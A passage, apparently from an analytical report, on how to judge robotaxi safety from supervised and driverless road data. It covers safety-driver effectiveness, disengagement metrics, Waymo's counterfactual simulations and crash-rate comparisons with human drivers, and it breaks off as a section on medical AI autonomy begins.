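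Assigning a crash to f can also be hard. In one logged case, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle in the test car's lane and steered into a parked car. The operator caused that crash but may have prevented a worse one.

Uber could have learned something about s from the cameras that filmed the operator in each car. Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, though they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Nobody had reported the operator in the fatal crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a reward for her performance. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds, but this lapse caused no crash and so does not appear in the crash record.

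### Passenger-seat monitors and remote staff

Until autumn 2017, Uber's test cars carried a second person in the passenger seat, who logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of protection and gave the driver more to do. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and added watching the road to the second person's job.

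If each of two people independently missed 10% of dangers, they would both miss only 1%. In practice, each may relax because the other is watching, or both may fail to see the same pedestrian in the dark, so the share they both miss is probably between 1% and 10%. Miles driven with two people on board are therefore weak evidence of how safe the car is with one person, and even weaker evidence of how safe it is with nobody on board.

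A company may also move the supervisor out of the driver's seat before removing them. A passenger-seat monitor with only a stop button can't steer around a cyclist, but can stop a car that is about to enter a flooded road. Miles driven with this monitor have a lower s than miles driven with a safety driver, but they should not count as unsupervised because s is not zero.

Remote staff are easier to overlook. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, point out that people elsewhere still monitor cars that companies and regulators call driverless. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 automated vehicle rules follows the car industry's standard definitions. It distinguishes remote assistants, who give the car information or advice when it can't proceed by itself, from remote drivers,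 who drive it.

An assistant can do almost nothing when a child runs into the road, because the crash would be over before anyone could answer a request for help. But an assistant may well prevent a crash when a car has stopped somewhere dangerous or can't interpret a closed road. A driverless record is therefore close to unsupervised for sudden collisions and partly supervised for slower dangers. The record also depends on staffing. If a company starts with one assistant per car and later has one for every 30 cars, it has changed the system that produced its record, even if the software is identical.

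### Why disengagement counts mislead

Crashes are rare in supervised testing, so people often count disengagements instead. A disengagement is any switch from automated to human driving, whether the car or the driver starts it. Some are near misses, and engineers can learn a lot from them. But Zhao and colleagues argue that disengagements per mile do not measure safety.

Safety drivers sometimes take over when they don't need to, because the ride is uncomfortable or they doubt that the car can handle an unfamiliar situation. They also sometimes fail to take over when they should. If neither the car nor the driver detects a danger and luck prevents a crash, no takeover is counted. A car that causes many needless takeovers can therefore have a worse takeover count than one that drives past dangers without detecting them.

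What counts as a disengagement varies too. Chen and Shladover note that California did not define the reporting requirement precisely enough for companies to report consistently. They cite a study of the events leading up to crashes that found 68% of disengagements happened in situations that would otherwise have led to an imminent collision. Schwall and colleagues, who included every switch to manual driving, found that fewer than 0.1% would have led to any contact. The two figures may both be right for the events they cover, so someone who knows only that a company had 100 disengagements can't tell whether most of them prevented a collision or almost none did.

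Publishing the number of takeovers also gives companies a reason to lower it without improving the car. They can do this by testing on easier roads or by telling safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which makes testing more dangerous.

California has dropped its requirement for disengagement reports, which the California DMV says "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report when a test driver takes over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the software from driving reliably. They must also report hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

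The new count should include fewer needless takeovers, but it could also leave out important ones. Uber's car in Tempe arguably did not malfunction, since it behaved as programmed. If the operator had looked up and braked in time, the company might have decided that the takeover didn't qualify. The department made the change after stakeholders asked to avoid burdensome reporting of routine takeovers. That aim is reasonable, but it still requires someone to judge which takeovers are routine.

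A falling trend in disengagements doesn't show that the latest version of a car is safe, because the data all come from previous versions. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues used 51 months of Waymo's data to forecast disengagements. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but warn against using them to decide whether a car is safe, because an overall improvement doesn't mean that every update is an improvement.

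Suppose a company has reduced its disengagements from one per 1,000 miles to one per 8,000 over 20 updates. Extending the trend gives a slightly lower rate for the next version. That forecast may prove correct even if the new version has a fault like the one that kept Zoox's cars from registering thick smoke, because such a rare fault hardly affects the count. Zhao and colleagues accept that a forecast could serve as the prior belief in a Bayesian calculation, but only if the company first removed the irrelevant disengagements, found the dangers missing from the data, and checked that forecasts made with 99% confidence were right about 99% of the time.

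### Simulating what would have happened

A developer can estimate h more directly by asking what the car would have done if the safety driver had not intervened. Schwall and colleagues did this for 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with trained operators around Phoenix in 2019. They also included 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020.

For each disengagement, they gave the driving software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from just before the operator took over, then simulated what the car would have done over the next few seconds. They checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else on the road. If it did, they replaced that person's recorded path with one from a model of how people react to an imminent collision.

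The last step avoids the false rear-end collisions that replaying recorded traffic produces. Suppose Waymo's software starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and keeps driving. The car behind never brakes in the recording, so in a replay it could hit the slowing Waymo car, even though its driver probably would have braked.

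Schwall and colleagues used the software version in the car at the time of each event. Newer software would probably have done better, but the result would have been misleading because engineers had already used these events to improve that software. The estimates therefore describe Waymo's cars in 2019.

The final list contains 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. It includes trivial ones, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Eight were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and in all eight another road user had broken a rule or made a mistake. None was likely to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

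These figures also give an estimate of s. Two of the simulated contacts are more serious versions of contacts that actually happened after the operator took over. Leaving out the one driverless crash, the supervised cars had 19 real contacts and would have had 46 without their operators, so the operators prevented 27, or 59%. They prevented five of the seven contacts that would have set off an airbag. The supervised cars had about three contacts per million miles, and would have had about 7.5 without their operators.

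The 59% value of s combines very different events, which may explain why it looks low for trained professionals. Of the 15 angled collisions, which typically happen at junctions, 14 are simulated, so the operators prevented or at least softened nearly all of them. Only two of the 16 rear-end collisions are simulated. In most of the others, someone ran into a Waymo car that had stopped or was slowing down, which a safety driver can do little to prevent. Multiplying all crashes by the average 1/(1 − s) would therefore give far too many rear-end collisions and far too few angled ones.

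The accuracy of the estimate of h depends on how well the simulation models other people's behavior. Waymo's model gave one fixed response to each situation. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated contacts might not have happened in reality, and that some disengagements without a simulated contact might have ended in a crash if the other driver had been distracted.

The second kind of error could be large. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact, so there must have been over 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. If each of the harmless ones had a one in 1,000 chance that somebody would react too late, they would have added about 27 contacts, more than doubling the number that the operators prevented. Schwall and colleagues suggest giving each outcome a probability instead of a yes or no, which would capture these cases.

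The researchers also have to judge how particular people would have behaved. In one event, a vehicle was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car braked to a stop and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. The researchers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. This was the cautious assumption, but Waymo makes such choices when evaluating its own cars, using proprietary models, so outsiders can't easily check them.

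A simulation of a few seconds also works better for some disengagements than for others. If the driver brakes for a cyclist, the outcome is clear almost at once, but if the driver takes over before confusing roadworks, the car might have made its worst mistake a minute later, after the simulation had ended.

The driverless miles are only a weak check on the rate of 7.5 contacts per million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 0.5 contacts on average in 65,000 driverless miles. They had one, and Schwall and colleagues had extended the period to include it. One contact over that distance is compatible with any rate from about 0.4 to 86 per million miles. The 6.1 million supervised miles are also too few to establish the rate of severe crashes. With none observed or simulated, the upper bound is about 0.5 per million miles, around 40 times the human rate of fatalities. Schwall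 and colleagues say that Waymo uses other methods to assess severe crashes.

### Silent running, planted faults and short trials

A company can avoid relying on supervisors by running the software while a person drives, which is often called shadow mode. The software receives the sensor data and computes what it would do, but doesn't control the car. Engineers then look for moments when its output differed from what the driver did. If the driver braked for a pedestrian the software never detected, the engineers have found a dangerous fault without putting anyone at additional risk. They can also test a new version this way before it drives at all.

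Silent running works best for testing perception, because whether a pedestrian is in the road doesn't depend on who is driving. It is less useful for testing decisions. If the software would have changed lanes and the driver didn't, the recording shows how traffic moved around a car that stayed in its lane, so engineers again need a simulation to estimate what would have happened. Many differences between the software's decisions and the driver's are harmless, or are mistakes by the driver. Because a person is driving, the software never has to recover from a situation that its own earlier decisions created.

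The company can also measure s by planting faults. It might make a test car drift out of its lane on a closed track, or reveal an obstacle that the car will ignore, and record how often the safety driver prevents a crash. Suppose the drivers prevent a crash in 90 of 100 planted faults. The 95% interval for s is then about 82% to 95%. If supervised cars crash at most once per million miles, the upper bound for unsupervised cars is between about 6 and 20 crashes per million miles, and a cautious assessor would use 20.

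Suppose instead that the drivers deal with all 100 planted faults. The crash record then can't be used to bound h, because s could be anything from about 97% to 100%, and distinguishing 99% from 99.9% would take thousands of planted faults. The useful evidence is in the interventions, since supervisors this good turn nearly every crash the car would have had into a takeover. More of the evidence is in the crashes when supervisors are poor.

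Planted faults have to surprise the driver. Drivers who know a test is coming will pay more attention, and frequent tests keep them more alert than ordinary driving does. Victor and colleagues used one surprise per driver, so they needed 76 drivers to get 76 results. The faults must also resemble the ones the car will really have. A driver who always corrects a drifting car may still react too slowly when the car suddenly brakes on a fast road.

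The most direct way to measure h is to remove the supervisor for a short trial. This avoids having to estimate s, except for the influence of remote staff, but the miles accumulate slowly and people could be injured. Suppose the supervised data can't rule out a driverless rate of ten injuries per million miles. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes 300,000 driverless miles without an injury. If that is the true rate, the cars would cause an average of three injuries over that distance. The company could limit the harm by stopping after the first injury, but there would still be a 95% chance of at least one.

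A company can reduce this risk by holding the trial on slow, quiet roads. When Uber resumed testing after the Tempe crash, it limited its cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop and still kept two people in each car. Results from such a trial apply directly only to similar roads.

### Supervised and driverless fleets in San Francisco

If supervisors prevent crashes, supervised cars should crash less often than driverless ones. Chen and Shladover compared the two in San Francisco, using reports that companies had filed with state and federal regulators. The supervised miles come from Waymo, Zoox, Lyft and Cruise between late 2019 and late 2022, and the driverless miles come from Waymo and Cruise in 2022 and 2023. For a human benchmark, they used Uber trips from 2020.

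| Fleet | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, human drivers | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Supervised automated cars | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | 0.99 million | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, unpaid rides | 0.46 million | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 0.27 million | 17 | 63.9 |

Waymo's driverless cars crashed slightly less often than the supervised fleet, but this does not show that safety drivers prevented nothing. Chance explains part of this result, as 14 crashes are compatible with any rate from about 8 to 24 per million miles. In addition, half of the supervised crashes happened while the automated car was stopped, when a safety driver can rarely help.

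Chen and Shladover suggest another reason, that supervised testing includes less mature software. A company tests experimental versions with a safety driver on board and removes the driver only from versions it trusts. Suppose half of the supervised miles use a mature version that would crash ten times per million miles on its own, and half use an experimental one that would crash 90 times. The average is 50, and safety drivers who prevent 80% of crashes reduce it to ten. The mature version also crashes ten times per million miles when driving alone, so the supervised and driverless records show the same crash rate even though the safety drivers prevented most crashes.

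Supervised data can therefore make a mature car look either better or worse than it is. To separate the effects, analysts would need the miles and crashes for each software version. Chen and Shladover's trend for supervised cars rises very slightly over time, but it combines all the companies, whose systems were at different levels of maturity. It is therefore weak evidence of whether any one company's cars were getting better or worse.

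The supervised rate also depends on whether analysts count crashes that follow a disengagement. In 26 of the 145 crashes, the safety driver had switched to manual driving just beforehand. Chen and Shladover count these against the automated system, since it was driving until moments before. Leaving them out would lower the rate from 15.7 to 12.9. A company could therefore report a lower rate for the same cars by counting only crashes in which the software was still in control at impact.

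The human benchmark is uncertain too. Uber drivers may not report every scrape, while companies had to report every driverless crash, even minor ones. Two studies of ride-hail cars in San Francisco, which Cruise used as its benchmark, estimated the human rate at 36.2 and 50.5 crashes per million miles, although Chen and Shladover think at least one of the methods may have overcounted. The driverless cars did more of their driving at night, when there is less traffic. Given these differences and the small number of driverless miles, Chen and Shladover draw no conclusion about whether the automated cars were safer than human drivers.

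The gap in crash rates between Cruise's driverless cars and the supervised fleet is too large to be due to chance. At the supervised rate, Cruise's cars would have had about 11 crashes over their combined distance, but they had 44. Reporting rules and driving hours may account for some of the difference, but Waymo's driverless cars were subject to similar rules and crashed about a quarter as often as Cruise's. The supervised rate, which pools four companies and includes the work of their safety drivers, did not indicate that two of those companies' cars would perform so differently from each other without anyone on board.

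## What does driverless road data show when compared with human driving?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Its crash record on those miles reflects the cars alone, apart from any help from remote staff, so there is no need to estimate how many crashes safety drivers prevented. The main difficulty now is setting a human benchmark, because many crashes go unreported and crash rates vary a lot, even within one city.

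### Building a fair comparison

Robotaxi and human crash records use different definitions of a crash. Until June 2025, robotaxi companies had to report any physical contact to NHTSA, including a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. People generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage. Waymo cites federal estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported.

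Analysts can add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human benchmark. If police hear about 68% of injury crashes, dividing the police count by 0.68 raises the benchmark by about 47%. Analysts can instead remove trivial crashes from the robotaxi record, or compare only crashes that are hard to hide, such as those that set off an airbag. Counting only airbag crashes requires the fewest assumptions but leaves fewer crashes to compare.

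The human and driverless crash rates also have to count the same thing. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo calculates that in 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the right benchmark is the rate of crashed vehicles. RAND's figure of 1.9 reported crashes per million miles counts crashes, and a company that used it would make its cars look about 1.7 times worse relative to human drivers than they are.

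Finally, the human miles should come from the same places, years and types of road as the driverless miles. Waymo's published comparisons cover surface streets, so the human figures exclude freeways too.

### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property or with a person driving, and events that weren't really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. They also dropped two incomplete reports, which left 736 crashes.

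For each of the 736 crashes, three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. At least two had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases. They judged 80 crashes reportable and 79 possibly reportable, and kept both groups, or 22% of the total. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo cars, and 64 of those cars were driverless.

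Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in this period and had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same four urban areas had 4.06 per million, based on about 900,000 crashed vehicles over 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

These results depend heavily on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample. Counting all of them gives 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers were sure people would report gives 0.5, 88% lower than the human rate. Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate. Even if the 39 crashes that the researchers were unsure about were all reportable, the researchers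 would have had to be wrong about 139 of the 308 they rejected.

An error that large seems unlikely. Across all companies, the federal data record police involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged not reportable. If 16% of the 308 Waymo crashes they rejected should have been counted, Waymo's rate would rise to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

### What two crashes in Austin can show

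The results differ between cities. The intervals in this table are based on a Poisson model of Waymo's crash counts, as in the earlier calculations, and cover only the uncertainty due to chance.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 (0.75–1.56) | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 (1.01–2.30) | 2.40 |
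| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 (0.43–2.53) | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.56 million | 3.60 (0.44–13.0) | 3.48 |

Waymo's crash rate in Austin was about 4% higher than the human rate, but this is almost no evidence that its cars were worse there. The interval runs from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Even if the cars had been 68% safer than people in Austin too, they would have had a 13% chance of two or more crashes.

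More driving has since narrowed the range. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with its benchmark of 3.25 for human drivers. That amounts to about 11 crashes, compared with about 68 expected at the benchmark rate.

The early data on cyclists were also inconclusive. Teoh and colleagues counted three Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% higher than the human rate, with an interval from 62% lower to 269% higher. In Waymo's later data, its cars had nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected from the human benchmark.

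### Waymo's own comparisons

Waymo has published a series of comparisons as its mileage has grown. In the first, covering 7.1 million driverless miles to October 2023, its researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. At 56.7 million miles they had enough data to separate eleven types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since updated the figures on its website:

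| Driverless miles | Data up to | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer crashes with serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | December 2025 | 82% | 83% | 92% |
| 220 million | March 2026 | 82% | 82% | 94% |
| 271 million | June 2026 | 82% | 82% | 95% |

Each row's total includes the miles from earlier rows, so the rows are not separate confirmations. Waymo (2026) added Atlanta in the March data, so the latest figures cover five areas.

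Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes by June 2026, compared with 1,024 predicted by the human benchmark. This is a reduction of about 82%, with a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 85% after allowing for chance in Waymo's count. The figures also imply three crashes with serious injury or death, compared with 58 predicted, which is a reduction of about 95%. The interval for this reduction is wider, from about 85% to 99%, because it is based on only three crashes.

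Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars ran into the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind about 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, though the interval barely includes no difference. Waymo's cars may prevent some of these collisions by braking more smoothly, but they can do little about a distracted driver behind them.

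### What insurance claims add

Insurers have a separate record of crashes, because people who want compensation file a claim whether or not they called the police. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, has worked with Waymo to compare liability claims against Waymo's cars with claims against human drivers.

Over the first 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. By the rule of three, the absence of injury claims over that distance only shows that their rate was below about 0.8 per million miles. A second study, of 25 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Waymo reports that both differences were statistically significant.

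Part of this advantage might come from driving new cars with modern safety features, so the second study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were still 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries, so newer vehicles explain little of the gap.

Liability claims depend on who was responsible for a crash as well as who was involved. If a driver runs into a Waymo from behind, the claim will usually be against that driver. The claims studies are therefore better evidence about crashes the Waymo causes than about all its crashes. They also aren't fully independent, since Waymo researchers took part in them.

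### What can now be said about deaths?

RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo was less than four million miles short of that total at the end of June and would have passed it in July, but its record includes deaths, so it does not meet RAND's condition.

In January 2025, a speeding vehicle in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that a passenger in one of the other cars died, and that this was the first fatal US crash involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo turning into a parking lot and was thrown into the path of another car. Boing Boing (2025) places that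 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

A third death followed in Dallas in August 2026. A car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The crash happened after Waymo's June cut-off and outside the five areas it analyses. The Waymo did not start the collision in any of the three cases.

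There may have been other fatal crashes, but Waymo's serious-injury category includes deaths, and its figures imply only three crashes in that category in the five areas by June. Its data therefore probably include two or three fatal crashes, unless Waymo was still waiting for a police report.

Two fatal crashes in 271 million miles give an upper bound of 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and three give 2.9. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in Waymo's cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. The usual US figure of 1.09 or 1.2 per 100 million miles is the wrong benchmark because it counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes, and it includes freeways.

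At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo's rate may therefore be a third or a half of the human rate, but chance could explain the gap. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes, and a 15% chance of three or fewer. Reaching 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower would take 286 million miles with two fatal crashes or 352 million with three.

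The human rate is also only approximately comparable, because Waymo's miles are spread across the cities differently from human drivers' miles. Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a difference in deaths, and it doesn't publish a separate death rate.

The data don't support applying the 95% reduction in serious crashes to deaths. In the human benchmarks, about one in ten crashes with serious injury or death is fatal. For Waymo, the proportion is two in three if the two known deaths are among its three serious crashes. These numbers are too small to show that Waymo's serious crashes are unusually deadly.

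A better reason for optimism is that Waymo's cars started none of the known fatal crashes. If we count that as zero failures, the upper bound on the rate at which its cars start fatal crashes is 1.1 per 100 million miles. A fair comparison would need the same rate for human drivers on the same roads. Waymo also used simulation to reconstruct human drivers' fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about known kinds of crash, but they can't reveal new kinds that the software might cause.

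### Could the data or the benchmark explain the gap?

One objection is that Waymo supplies its own mileage, which even the IIHS study relies on because US rules don't require companies to publish miles. Inflated mileage could explain that study's entire 68% difference only if Waymo had reported more than three times the distance it drove.

Missing crashes are a more plausible problem. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, but Cruise failed to report fully a 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Companies also write the crash descriptions that researchers read. Jang found that these descriptions left out the injury in 7.5% of crashes with a recorded injury, and the airbag deployment in 18% of crashes with a recorded deployment. Teoh and colleagues took airbag deployments from the data fields as well as the descriptions, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate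 it.

The choice of benchmark matters more. Waymo adjusts the police figures for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Dividing the IIHS human injury rates by 0.68 shows roughly how much of the difference between the two benchmarks comes from each adjustment:

| City | IIHS human injury crashes per million miles | After correction for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
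|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes accounts for almost the whole difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than three times as high as the IIHS figure even after this correction. The IIHS figure covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's cars have mostly driven in the dense city, where crashes are more common. Waymo's weighting is therefore reasonable, but its 90% reduction in San Francisco depends on that weighting much more than its 71% reduction in Phoenix does.

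Without either adjustment, the IIHS rates imply that human drivers would have had about 373 injury crashes over Waymo's miles in these four cities. Waymo had about 175, or 53% fewer, even though the comparison counts every alleged injury for Waymo but only police-recorded injuries for human drivers. Correcting for unreported crashes but not for location raises the reduction to 68%. Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers under each of these benchmarks, though the size of the reduction varies greatly.

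Both benchmarks also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo can compare its software with a careful driver in simulation, but not on the road, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. The road data therefore show only that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver in these places.

Waymo's routes might also be easier. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that its cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Crashes at low speed tend to be less severe. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes, which suggests its cars do a larger share of their driving at night, when crash rates are generally higher. Neither study could adjust for speed limits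 or time of day, because the human mileage data don't include them. The studies also contain almost no evidence about snow, since Waymo's cities get very little.

Robotaxis often drive empty, so their crashes can injure fewer people. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Six of those 31 had an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with passengers. If the empty cars had carried passengers and that share had been equally high for them, Waymo's rate of crashes with an injury or unknown outcome would have been about 66% below the human rate instead of 75%. Waymo says that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction is 82% for both airbag crashes and injury crashes.

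The hardest objection to answer is that the software keeps changing. Waymo pools its miles because dividing them by version would leave too few crashes in each group, but a pooled figure is slow to reflect a change in safety. If Waymo's injury crash rate had risen by half at the end of March 2026, the overall reduction through June would have fallen only from 82% to about 80%. Teoh and colleagues found a lower rate in 2024 than in 2023, which is reassuring about the versions in use then, but the record can't show that the latest version is as safe as the earlier ones. Quarterly figures would reveal a large change sooner but would be too imprecise to detect a small one.

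### Harms that the crash rate leaves out

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

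This crash doesn't count in Waymo's published rates, because it happened on a freeway and nothing touched the Waymo. Police data on human drivers also leave out cars that nothing touched. But stopping in a dangerous place may be a more typical mistake for a robotaxi than for a person, so leaving them out could favour robotaxis.

The US 101 crash is one of 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that Understanding AI reviewed. Each caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. In another 12, something hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction, and in 12 more, someone ran into a moving one. Nothing touched the Waymo in two, and the remaining four were mixed or unclear. The reviewers concluded that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, it was nearly always by being too cautious. The review relies on Waymo's own descriptions, so it may be too generous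 to the company, but many basic facts, such as which car was stationary, would be hard to disguise.

A driverless car that stays stopped out of caution can make an injury worse. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. This counts as one injury in the crash data, however long the car stayed on his foot. Other harms involve no crash. A passenger in Miami described a Waymo that stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp and blocked it for 45 minutes while other cars swerved around it.

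Some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete (Hawkins, 2026). To measure the harm driverless cars cause by blocking traffic or stopping somewhere dangerous, companies would have to publish how often this happens, how long it lasts, and what happens as a result. A comparable human rate would be hard to find, because police don't usually record a driver who blocks a ramp and then leaves.

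Robotaxis could also add traffic by driving empty between passengers. If they have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, they would have to drive more than about 5.6 miles for every human mile they replace to increase the total number of injury crashes. The extra traffic would therefore reduce the safety benefit but is unlikely to cancel it.

### Why other companies' crash rates are missing

The IIHS study found 41 reportable crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars and 64 involving Waymo's. This doesn't show that Cruise was safer, because Cruise may have driven much less. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* noted in July 2026 that Waymo was the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily published its driverless mileage.

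Tesla's October report has since given a total distance, but a comparison like the IIHS one also needs miles by city and year, and descriptions of the crashes. Understanding AI found that Tesla had redacted almost all the important details from its reports to NHTSA. In February 2026, the Chinese operator Apollo Go announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but China's government doesn't publish crash data.

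In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), IIHS president David Harkey said the current system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues want companies to report miles every month, broken down by location and whether anyone was supervising. Researchers could then calculate crash rates for every company without reading hundreds of descriptions.

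In November 2026, Jang compared the share of driverless-car crashes of each type with the shares in a national sample of police-reported crashes. This comparison needs no mileage data because it doesn't measure how often the cars crash. A language model sorted the companies' crash descriptions into the standard federal types. The comparison with human drivers used 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, of which 576 involved cars with no human driver on board.

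Two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried. The driverless share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share for crashes in which one vehicle turns across the path of another, and 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share for single-vehicle crashes.

A fleet can have a smaller share of single-vehicle crashes than human drivers without having fewer crashes per mile. If human drivers have 20 single-vehicle crashes and 80 others over some distance, a fleet with 20 single-vehicle crashes and 180 others over the same distance has half the share but twice as many crashes in total. With Waymo's mileage, the IIHS could compare rates directly, and it found 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile than for human drivers. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for companies that keep their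 mileage private.

Errors by the language model are unlikely to explain the result for single-vehicle crashes, because it put too many crashes in that category. The result for turning crashes is less certain. Jang calculated an upper limit on these crashes from the vehicles' recorded movements, not the model's labels. When Jang weighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which driverless cars operate, that limit was too high to rule out that turning crashes make up at least as large a share of driverless crashes as of human crashes.

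Jang also found that careless use of the federal data can create false differences. Companies often tow a robotaxi after slight damage because it can't resume driving by itself. Counting every crash that led to a tow as serious made reversing crashes look over-represented by a factor of ten among driverless cars. When Jang counted a tow only if the other vehicle needed one, no reversing crashes were left in the sample.

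The study covers every company that files reports, but Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes. The clearest result for the other companies is about rear-end collisions. In these collisions, human drivers hit the car in front as often as they are hit from behind. Driverless cars hit the car in front only 0.12 times as often as they were hit from behind. Without Waymo, the ratio was 0.14 (95% interval 0 to 0.45), so the other companies' cars also seem to be hit from behind much more often than they hit the car in front. The ratio does not measure how many miles they drive between crashes.

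## What evidence lets a medical AI act without a clinician's approval?

A medical AI's decisions are easier to check than a driverless car's. A specialist can examine a patient the AI has just diagnosed, so the developer can count wrong diagnoses without waiting for someone to come to harm. Most driverless miles, by contrast, pass without a crash, and nobody checks whether each decision along the way was right. Patients can also agree to join a trial, unlike the pedestrians around a test car. If researchers assign some patients at random to ordinary care, they can compare the AI's results with those of human clinicians.

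Harm is harder to count in medicine. A patient whose eye disease goes undetected may lose sight years later. A patient who bleeds after an unsuitable prescription may go to a hospital that does not know about the AI. Developers therefore tend to have better data on errors than on injuries.

### The first autonomous diagnosis

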